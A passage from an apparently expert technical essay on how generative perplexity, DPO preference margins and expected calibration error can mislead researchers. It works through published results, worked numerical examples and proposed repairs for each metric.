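| Writes all four in R's proportions | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 | 3.60 | 0 |
| Writes only the top two, in R's proportions | 0.68 | 0.36 | 1.04 | 2.83 | infinite |
| Always writes the top one | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.50 | infinite |

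The perfect copy of R ranks last. In general, no generator can score better than one that always emits the text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability, because an average can't be lower than its smallest value.

The divergence is lowest when G equals R, so Franca and Tong overstate their point when they write that both terms favour concentrated distributions. In the table, the divergence rises as the generator narrows, but by less than the entropy falls.

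The direction of the divergence also matters, because KL(P‖G) penalises omissions heavily, and is infinite if G never produces some text that occurs in P, while KL(G‖P) mainly penalises producing text that is rare in P. If G produced only 1% of real text, measured by probability and in the right proportions, KL(G‖P) would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats per text. Over 1,024 tokens that is 0.0045 nats per token, which would raise perplexity by less than half a percent. So even if researchers could subtract H(G), the metric would barely penalise a model that left out 99% of real text.

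### Word lists that score like trained models

Franca and Tong built four samplers that need no training, only counts of common tokens and phrases. Top-k draws every token independently from the k most common ones. Mirror draws half a text this way and then repeats it. Phrase bank strings together common five-token phrases at random. Periodic cycles through the k most common tokens in order of frequency until the text is long enough, so it produces the same text every time.

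They compared these samplers with 12 trained generators on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They also ranked all 16 on six measures of how closely a set of outputs resembles a set of real texts. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Word entropy within a text (nats) | Average rank of 16 on likeness to real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | – |
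| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 12.00 |
| Periodic-400 (untrained) | 19.6 | 5.93 | 15.08 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 4.00 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 5.20 | 5.67 |
| Left-to-right baseline | 35.3 | 5.58 | 2.58 |
| Mirror-5000 (untrained) | 40.8 | 5.20 | 13.17 |
| Phrase bank (untrained) | 60.7 | 4.63 | 13.50 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| Top-64 (untrained) | 99.9 | 3.78 | 15.58 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 5.08 |

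Periodic-400 repeats a list of 400 tokens that begins with the most common punctuation marks and words, such as "the", "to" and "of". It has a lower generative perplexity than Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. GPT-2 Large predicts repeated text well, which probably explains most of the low score. Shorter lists repeat more often and score even lower. Several scored between 4.73 and 7.14, far below real text, with word entropies inside the range of the trained models.

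The top-64 and phrase-bank samplers have lower word entropy than any trained generator in the comparison, so the usual entropy check would have made them look suspicious.

The re-ranking matters more for published research. CoBit-M has the lowest generative perplexity of the trained generators but the worst average rank. Its outputs score 0.545 on Self-BLEU, a measure of shared phrases that is 1 for identical texts, compared with 0.050 for real text. RePlaid has a far worse generative perplexity than CoBit-M but ranks second overall, behind the left-to-right baseline. When Franca and Tong gave CoBit-M and another model, ELF-B, more sampling steps, generative perplexity fell below that of real text, while energy distance, one of the six measures, steadily worsened.

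Generative perplexity seems to track fluency for ordinary models. Its ranking of the 12 trained generators had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large language model that judged the texts in pairs. But Nemotron never saw several outputs from the same model together, and it ranked CoBit-M third of the 12. Human raters ranked CoBit-M ninth, though they read only 35-word openings and made 300 comparisons in all.

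### Why adding word entropy doesn't help

Repetitive text often gets a low generative perplexity, so researchers usually report token entropy alongside it. They count how often each token occurs within a text, compute the entropy of those frequencies, and average over the texts. A text that repeats one token scores 0, and OpenWebText averages about 5.4 nats. However, the calculation doesn't compare texts with each other, so a model can score well by generating the same varied text every time.

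Two results from 2026 show that using the same two numbers more carefully can't fix this. Every possible text can be plotted as a point, with its loss under the scorer on one axis and its word entropy on the other. A generator's average loss and average entropy form a weighted average of these points, which lies inside the polygon that encloses them all.

That polygon divides into triangles whose corners are texts. The averages fall in one of the triangles, so some mixture of its three corner texts has exactly the same averages. Jiang and colleagues prove this for texts of equal length. Amin, Yin and Khanna prove in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) that the best trade-offs between the two scores lie on the polygon's edge, where two texts are enough. The argument applies to any two scores computed on one text at a time, so a better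 scorer wouldn't help. More samples wouldn't help either, because they only make the estimates of the same two averages more precise.

Jiang and colleagues picked a passage of real text with a low loss and above-average word entropy and copied it 1,024 times. The copies scored better than 1,024 different real texts on both metrics, with a generative perplexity of 6.43 compared with 14.91 and a word entropy of 5.735 compared with 5.436.

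Subtracting H(G) itself would fix the metric, but nobody can estimate it from samples of this size without strong assumptions. If all 1,024 texts are different, the simplest estimate is ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whether the model can write two thousand different texts or billions. Real text has a loss of about 2.84 nats per token under GPT-2 Large, so its entropy could be as high as 2,900 nats per text.

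Franca and Tong tested a measure that can be computed from samples, the entropy of the token at each position across texts. This entropy is zero for Periodic, so dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of this entropy removes Periodic's advantage. But Mirror's second half is a copy of its first half, so it varies just as much between texts. After the adjustment, Mirror scored better than every trained diffusion model.

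### A rounding error that flattered published scores

The metric had already misled researchers by accident. Several papers had reported that masked diffusion models could beat left-to-right models on generative perplexity if they took enough sampling steps. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the score fell below 15 as the number of steps approached 50,000, but one of the resulting texts included "lane lane lane on the right lane".

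They traced the problem to the way the programs drew random tokens. For each token, the program picked a random number u between 0 and 1 and added a random bonus, −ln(−ln u), to the log of the token's probability. It then chose the token with the largest total. In exact arithmetic, this method picks every token with the right probability. But the largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so the bonus could not exceed about 16.6. With 64-bit numbers, it can reach about 36.7. Improbable tokens need a large bonus to be chosen, so the lower limit made them even rarer. The effect resembled lowering the temperature below 1, which concentrates probability on a model's most probable tokens.

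This limit hardly affects left-to-right models, but the diffusion samplers used a single draw to decide both whether to fill in a blank and which token to use. At the start of a 10,000-step run, a given blank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being filled at each step, so a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should be chosen once in 100 million draws. Zheng and colleagues' formula implies that it was chosen nearly 400 times less often, while the limit barely affected a token with a probability of one half. Adding steps made this distortion worse, although it should have made the samples more accurate.

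| Random numbers used (2,048 steps) | Word entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| 64-bit, with the 32-bit limit imposed | 5.12 | 28.64 |

Each row is based on only eight texts, but the gap is large, and the last row isolates the cause. With correct sampling, masked diffusion models scored around 100, while comparable left-to-right models scored below 40. The reported advantage came from the incorrect sampling, and nothing suggests that the error was deliberate.

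Some researchers, including Zekri and colleagues, now sample with 64-bit numbers, but others may still use 32-bit numbers. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues published a comparison in which MDLM, a masked diffusion model, had a generative perplexity of 42.25 and a word entropy of 5.28 at 1,024 steps. Amin and colleagues measured 42.5 and 5.33 for the public MDLM with 32-bit sampling, and 107.1 and 5.63 with 64-bit sampling. Jiang and colleagues therefore probably used 32-bit sampling for MDLM, which would also affect its scores on their other metrics.

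Lowering the temperature can also improve the text itself. When a diffusion model fills two blanks in the same step, it draws the tokens independently and may pair "New" with "Angeles". A lower temperature favours more probable tokens, which makes such mismatches less common. Amin and colleagues kept the public MDLM's weights unchanged but lowered the temperature to 0.9 and went back to 32-bit sampling. At 64 steps, generative perplexity fell from 154.9 to 41.3. A language model judged the outputs in groups, and its ratings out of 10 rose from 4.69 to 5.00 for quality and from 8.28 to 8.79 for diversity.

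Perplexity fell by almost three quarters while judged quality improved slightly, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. The lower temperature also made the model's predictions of held-out text worse in all 15 comparisons. Generative perplexity alone could not have revealed that shifting probability mass improved the samples but made the model a worse predictor.

### Frontiers, distances and groups

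If the divergence stays the same, cutting H(G) by 0.3 nats per token lowers generative perplexity by 26%. In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) showed that modest temperature changes, between 0.875 and 1, could reverse the ranking of three models. They propose running each model at many temperatures rather than a single setting, plotting the two usual metrics, generative perplexity and word entropy, against each other, and comparing the models where their entropies match.

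This method would have caught the rounding error, since the plot would have shown the faulty sampler's lower word entropy. It assumes that the model with higher word entropy also has the higher H(G). Periodic-400 violates this assumption, with the highest word entropy in Franca and Tong's comparison but an H(G) of zero. The method suits ordinary models that differ mainly in temperature, but it can't detect a model that repeats itself from one text to the next.

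Distributional distances compare whole collections of texts. MAUVE clusters texts using features computed by GPT-2 Large, then compares how real and generated texts are spread over the clusters. A score of 1 is best. Jiang and colleagues introduced Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), which compares the similarity of texts within each collection with the similarity across the two, and for which a score of 0 is best. They tested both metrics on altered collections of real text.

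| 1,024 texts | Generative perplexity | Word entropy | MAUVE | KTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different real texts | 14.91 | 5.436 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One passage copied 1,024 times | 6.43 | 5.735 | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| Each text repeats its own passage | 4.62 | 5.263 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Unrelated easy passages joined together | 11.42 | 5.584 | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| Repetitive and joined texts mixed | 11.37 | 5.441 | 0.639 | 0.029 |

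All four altered collections have better generative perplexity than real text, while both distances get worse. But the distances also have weaknesses. In a separate test on shorter texts, Jiang and colleagues replaced 13 tokens in the middle of every text with tokens from another text, and MAUVE fell only from 0.960 to 0.958. KTD grows with the square of the share of bad outputs, so a fault in 1% of texts counts one ten-thousandth as much as the same fault in every text. Franca and Tong found that changing the model that supplies the features could move ELF-M from second place to ninth.

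They also propose a distance that separates the two directions of the KL divergence. They fit one compressor to real texts and another to generated texts, then measure how many extra bits per byte each needs for the other's texts. ELF-M's outputs take only 0.050 extra bits per byte with the real-text compressor, but real texts take 0.181 with the compressor fitted to ELF-M's outputs. The model writes plausible text but leaves out part of what people write. The compressors use at most 2.5 bytes of preceding text, so the distance measures spelling and short letter patterns, not whether a text makes sense.

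None of these distances would detect a model that copied random documents from its training data. Its outputs would be real texts, so they would score about as well as the top row of the table. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) raised the same problem for images. A lookup table of training images produces convincing samples but predicts unseen images badly.

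In Amin and colleagues' GroupEval, a language model reads eight outputs at once, rates each one and sorts them by content. Eight different texts get 10 for diversity, two texts that appear four times each get 3.3, and eight copies of one text get 0. They used it to compare MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a model trained to need fewer steps. DiDi-Instruct's generative perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower, but its quality rating was no higher in any of eight comparisons, and its diversity score was lower in all of them. Each comparison used only 40 outputs per model. The outputs often repeated sensible passages, which may explain why generative perplexity and GroupEval disagreed.

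Small groups of samples can fail to show that a model is drawing on a limited set of texts. If a model chose at random from a library of 100 fixed texts, about 75% of groups of eight would contain no repeats. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting duplicates and near-duplicates across the whole collection, which would reveal this repetition with little extra effort.

### The opposite weakness of likelihood

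Exact likelihood on held-out text would detect both the lookup table and the endlessly repeated passage, because a model's loss is infinite on any text it gives probability 0. Likelihood has almost the opposite weakness, as Theis and colleagues show with an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre.

A generator that samples from a good model p 1% of the time and from pure noise q the other 99% gives a real text x a probability of at least 0.01p(x). Its loss on x is therefore at most −ln p(x) + ln 100, which is only 4.6 nats more than p's loss, although 99% of its output is noise. Over 1,024 tokens, the increase is at most 0.0045 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to 20.09. The 4.6-nat figure is the same as for the generator that left out 99% of real text, but with the direction of the divergence reversed.

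The penalty is small because the mixture incurs it only once per text. After a few words of sensible text, noise is a very unlikely source, and the mixture predicts the rest almost as well as p does. Theis and colleagues point out that such a model can still work well at classifying images or filling in missing parts. By the same reasoning, a text version would continue a sensible prompt sensibly, even though nearly everything it wrote unprompted would be noise.

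Reporting both generative perplexity and held-out loss doesn't prevent a mixture that repeats one passage from scoring well on both. If p has a generative perplexity of 100 and the noise is replaced with the single passage that Jiang and colleagues copied, the mixture's generative perplexity would be about 6.6, well below that of real text, and its held-out loss would rise by at most 0.0045 nats per token. Counting duplicates would immediately reveal the repetition.

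## Preference margins that grow while the preferred answer becomes less likely

Researchers mostly use generative perplexity to compare finished models, but developers train models directly on preference margins. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people or another model mark the better one, and train the model to favour it over the other. A popular training method rewards only the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, and this gap can widen while both become less likely.

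### The loss of direct preference optimisation

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They assume people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). They then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model.

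Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The ideal model under this penalty gives an answer y the probability

p(y) = p_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Z is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) for one pair is therefore

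−ln σ( β [ ln(p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected)) ] ).

This loss is the negative log score for predicting which answer people prefer, so it is a proper score for that prediction, but not for the model's distribution over answers. If training halves the probabilities of both answers, the loss stays the same.

The preference margin is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If the two answers start at −10 and −12, the margin starts at 2.

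| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −12 | 2 | 0.693 |
| Both answers fall | −15 | −25 | 10 | 0.371 |
| The chosen answer rises | −5 | −15 | 10 | 0.371 |

The last two rows have the same margin and the same loss, but the chosen answer has become about 148 (e⁵) times less likely in one and 148 times more likely in the other.

Developers often report preference accuracy as well. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines it as the share of pairs in which the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's is higher than under the reference model, with half credit for ties. It also points out that both answers may have lost probability. The chosen answer doesn't have to be more likely than the rejected one, either. If the chosen answer's log-probability (natural log) goes from −12 to −15 and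 the rejected answer's from −10 to −14, the pair counts as correct, although the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one.

### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the training loss. They call the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

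A single long answer has so little probability that lowering it further hardly matters. The chosen answer in the example had a log-probability of −10, which is a probability of 0.0045%. Training does harm when it also moves probability away from the many similar answers. This is easier to see with one-word answers, because a single one can have most of the probability.

Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the chosen and rejected answers were single tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two training steps, averaged over runs.

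| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | " No", "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", " Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No" |

They explain the rise of "Yes" geometrically. A model's raw output for each token is the dot product of its internal state and a vector for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

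Suppose for simplicity that the vectors are single numbers: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is 1 − 2 = −1, so one step of size 1 raises the output for "Yes" by 1 and lowers "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, they now have 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03. "No" goes from three to about eight times as likely as "Never", but the model will now usually answer "Yes".

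Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the chosen token's probability. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this one-token setting, the chosen token could not lose probability if only those vectors changed. The drop in its probability comes from changes in the model's internal state, and it tends to be larger when the two answers are similar.

The worst effects in this experiment were often temporary. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40 after five steps of training to prefer "No" over "Never". By step 25, the tokens that had gained the most were " no" and " No", which differ from "No" only in spacing or capitals. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Sure" had recovered completely by step 100. So the experiment shows that probability can move to an opposite answer, at least temporarily.

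### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The same paper reports a more worrying result from a realistic setting. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. They sampled two answers from each model for every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and marked refusals as better than compliance. A separate reward model broke ties.

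After one pass of DPO over the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate on them fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell by an average of 59.2 nats in Gemma and 48.1 in Llama.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the models were mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". When the researchers instead trained on human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, the preferred answers became more likely and the models did not become less safe. The researchers had used the largest learning rate that kept training stable, so a lower rate might do less damage. They don't claim that DPO usually has this effect, since many developers have used it successfully.

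### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a different explanation, based on the softmax. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely token frees very little probability, but it can still move a lot of probability between the other tokens.

Suppose a model gives tokens A, B, C and D the probabilities below, and one training step lowers D's probability. In the simplest case, the step adds each token's current probability to its raw output and subtracts 1 from D's. A gets the largest increase because it was the most likely.

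| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 |
| C (chosen) | 0.09 | 0.056 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 |

A's probability rose by 0.103, mostly at the expense of B and C, while D's fell by only 0.008. The chosen token lost more than a third of its probability, but the ratio of its probability to the rejected token's rose from 9 to about 26.

DPO also pushes the chosen answer's probability up, which partly offsets the squeeze. At the first token where the two answers differ, the preceding text is the same for both, and in this simple case the squeeze cancels exactly. The two pushes no longer cancel at later tokens, because the preceding text differs.

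To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of answer during DPO, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones. All of them became less likely. But when they took the most probable token at each position of the chosen answer, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model had become much more confident in what it already favoured, which might explain why some models repeat phrases after long DPO training.

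If this explanation is right, DPO should work better when the model has written the rejected answers itself, because training is then less likely to push down an answer that was already improbable. But this can't be a complete remedy, because refusal rates still fell in the refusal experiment, where the models had written both answers in every pair.

### Repairs

The most direct fix is to add a likelihood term, −λ ln p(chosen), to the loss. With λ = 0.1, the term adds 1.5 to the loss in the earlier example if the chosen answer's log-probability falls to −15, but only 0.5 if it rises to −5, so the two outcomes no longer have the same loss. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron used a term of this kind. In the refusal experiment, adding such a term prevented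 the drop in refusals.

Filtering out pairs with similar answers worked even better there. To measure similarity, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over each answer, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. On UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, this score correctly ranked groups of pairs by how much probability their preferred answers would lose, while edit distance, which counts differences in wording, did not.

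The refusal experiment used a version of the score that corrects for length and kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs. Refusals rose more than they did with the likelihood term. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept. A developer who filtered this strictly would need a very large supply of pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which still calls displacement a critical issue, proposes keeping the similar or noisy pairs but not training on their margins. It uses them to look for small changes to the model that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

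Ren and Sutherland weaken the squeeze by fine-tuning the model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before starting DPO, which makes the rejected answers less improbable. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) compared this repair with several modified losses on Pythia-410M, a small open model. IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. Cal-DPO ties the implied rewards to a fixed target, and DPO-Shift weakens the push on every rejected answer. Their method, Gate-DPO, weakens that push only when the rejected answer is already improbable. The table shows changes in log-probability since the start of DPO, with unrelated answers in the last column.

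| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Fine-tuning on both answers, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and Gate-DPO have exactly the same margin, but the likelihood of unrelated answers fell much further under IPO. The two methods with the largest margins lowered the likelihood of chosen and unrelated answers much more than IPO, Cal-DPO or Gate-DPO did. Ren and Sutherland's repair protected unrelated answers somewhat, as they had found, but it didn't stop the chosen answers from becoming less likely.

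*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) traces the problem to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If t is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, the answer contributes t ln t to the penalty, weighted by its old probability. This contribution is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, so an answer adds less to the penalty if it loses 63% of its probability than if its probability stays the same.

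Normalisation prevents this when the penalty covers every possible answer, because they can't all lose probability. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the answers in the training data. Under that penalty, the best solution cuts each of those answers to at most 37% of its old probability, as long as some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. The proof shows that the DPO loss permits this fall, but not that training must produce it. Their replacement, SquaredPO, uses the penalty (ln t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In their tests training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

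*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same problem in models that read images as well as text. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already distinguishes well but that still produce large, noisy updates. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead of the loss, to restrain these updates in the directions where they grow fastest.

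### Some of the fall is expected

The preferred answer's likelihood is not a reliable measure of harm either. In the refusal experiment, the preferred answers still lost 45.7 nats in Gemma and 27.7 in Llama after filtering, but gained 20.2 and 28.6 with the likelihood term. The filtered models nevertheless refused more often than those trained with the likelihood term.

*From r to Q* (2024) argues that likelihoods should fall during DPO. Because the log score is proper, any change from the reference model lowers the average log-probability of answers sampled from that model. The drop equals the KL divergence from the reference model to the new one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. The average log-probability changes by (ln 1.8 + ln 0.2)/2 = −0.51, even if the first answer is far better.

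Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO, so those answers resemble the model's own samples and, like them, should become less likely during DPO. When the paper's experiment skipped that step, the chosen answers stayed more likely than they were at the start. I find this explanation of the fall convincing, but it doesn't show that a fall of any size is harmless. The paper also warns that DPO shifts probability from all the answers in the data to extrapolated ones, which could cause overfitting.

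Shi and colleagues tested whether a higher likelihood for the chosen answers helps, using Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and three preference losses. Neither a higher likelihood nor a larger margin reliably improved win rates, and very large margins often went with lower win rates. A higher likelihood went with better recall of facts, while a slightly lower one tended to make outputs more varied and improve performance on new prompts. A reward model judged the wins, so these results depend on how well it reflects human preferences.

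They suggest two warning signs that the fall has gone too far. One is a drop in the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which suggests that tokens outside the chosen answers are starting to dominate. The other is a drop in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes the output more random and can cause a model to switch languages partway through. Developers can't tell from either sign whether the answers that gained probability are good or bad, so they still need to sample answers and check them, as Razin and colleagues did by counting refusals.

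## Calibration error and the forecaster who always says the average

To help users judge which answers to trust, researchers often ask a model to state its confidence in each one, then check those confidence levels with expected calibration error (ECE). ECE doesn't measure resolution, which is how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones, so a model that always states its average accuracy gets a nearly perfect score.

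To compute ECE, researchers group the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers n_b in each bin out of N in total:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|.

The root-mean-square (RMS) version squares the gaps, averages them in the same way and takes the square root. It gives large gaps more weight, and for the same bins it is never lower than ECE. Bins can hold equal numbers of answers instead of having equal widths. *AssertBench* (2025), for example, sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of 50.

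### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 90% of the 500 easy ones right and 30% of the 500 hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 60%. The table compares three ways of stating confidence in the same answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Confidence on easy / hard questions | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | AUROC |
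|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 90% / 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
| 95% / 40% | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.156 | 0.81 |

The model that always says 60% puts every answer in one bin, where 60% are right, so there is no gap between its confidence and its accuracy. But its forecasts can't help a user find the riskiest answers to check. The model in the last row is somewhat overconfident, but a user could use its confidence to find the hard questions, which contain 350 of the 400 errors. It has the worst ECE but a much better Brier score than the constant forecast.

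### Beating the usual repairs

Chidambaram and Ge (2025), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, compared the constant forecast with real calibration methods. They used a popular pretrained image classifier and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which belong to 1,000 classes. They fitted each method on 10,000 images and tested it on the other 40,000.

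Three of the methods are standard. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin, and isotonic regression fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy. The paper's own method, mean replacement, measures the classifier's accuracy on the 10,000 pictures and assigns that number as the confidence for every test picture. It divides the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes.

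| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 5.06% | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 4.53% | infinite | 0.241 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement more than doubles the untouched classifier's log loss, yet it would look like the best method by a wide margin in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE. Its log loss follows from the accuracy alone, because the method discards everything in the classifier's probabilities for individual pictures except which class came first. A correct prediction has a loss of −ln 0.8514 = 0.16 nats, a wrong one has a loss of −ln(0.1486/999) = 8.81, and the weighted average is 1.45.

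Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy and calibration error, or focus on them, including two early studies of language models from 2020. They don't claim that any of these papers used the trick, and they note that later work has confirmed many of the findings. They recommend reporting a proper score together with the calibration error that matches it. For the Brier score, that is the squared version of ECE.

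They also propose a diagram that plots accuracy against confidence, with a band around the curve. At each confidence level, the width of the band is the part of the loss that miscalibration doesn't explain. The diagram also shows how often the model uses each level. Mean replacement appears as a single confidence level with a very wide band.

### An honest forecaster can score worse

In the 1,000-question example, the constant forecast and the fully informed one had the same ECE because the observed frequencies matched the true ones exactly. On a real test, the observed and true frequencies differ by chance, which gives the constant forecast an advantage.

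The forecaster who always says 60% has all 1,000 answers in one bin, where the observed accuracy differs from 60% by about 1.0 percentage point on average. The informed forecaster has 500 answers in each of two bins, where the average differences are 1.1 points for the easy questions and 1.6 for the hard ones, giving an ECE of about 1.35 points. Both forecasters state true frequencies, but the informed one gets the worse score because smaller bins are noisier.

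Expected calibration error (ECE) can penalize an honest forecaster for making finer distinctions. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes a forecaster who knows and reports the exact chance of each event, when the chances are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If every distinct forecast has its own bin, each bin contains a single outcome, either 0 or 1. The forecast and the outcome then differ by at least one third in every bin, so the ECE is also at least one third. Always saying 50% would give an ECE near zero.

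They also prove that, for any set of forecasts and outcomes, replacing every forecast with the average forecast can't raise ECE or any of the other established calibration measures they examine. ECE can't rise because identical forecasts all fall in one bin, where overestimates can cancel underestimates. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. If it assigns 100% confidence to its easy answers and 20% to its hard ones, its ECE is 0.10. If it assigns the average, 60%, to every answer, its ECE is 0.

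*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem. It calls a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error, at least approximately, by stating them. A measure that is always 0 meets this definition, so the paper also requires that the error become negligible for correct forecasts of repeated independent events and stay substantial for systematically wrong ones. The Brier score fails the first of these added requirements, because even correct forecasts score 0.15 in the 1,000-question example.

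Hartline and colleagues found a measure that meets all three requirements exactly, provided the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a point between 0 and 1. In each bin it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result over all splitting points.

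Most importantly, the measure no longer divides each squared total by the size of its bin. Variances of independent outcomes add, so chance contributes the same amount however the forecasts are grouped. In the example, that amount is (500 × 0.09 + 500 × 0.21) / 1,000² = 0.00015, whether there is one bin or two. Anything above it comes from wrong forecasts, so no one can get a better score than the honest forecaster by merging bins.

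The constant forecast is still penalized only slightly. With exactly 500 questions of each kind, it also scores 0.00015. If the questions are drawn at random from a large pool, the share of easy ones varies, and the constant forecast's expected error rises to 0.24 / 1,000 = 0.00024. That is worse than the honest forecast's error, but the difference disappears as the test grows, while the Brier scores stay at 0.24 and 0.15. The small penalty is unavoidable because a forecaster who always states the correct average is calibrated, so a calibration measure has to give an error near zero on a long test. A truthful measure therefore gives forecasters little incentive to learn more, even though it removes the incentive to hide what they know.

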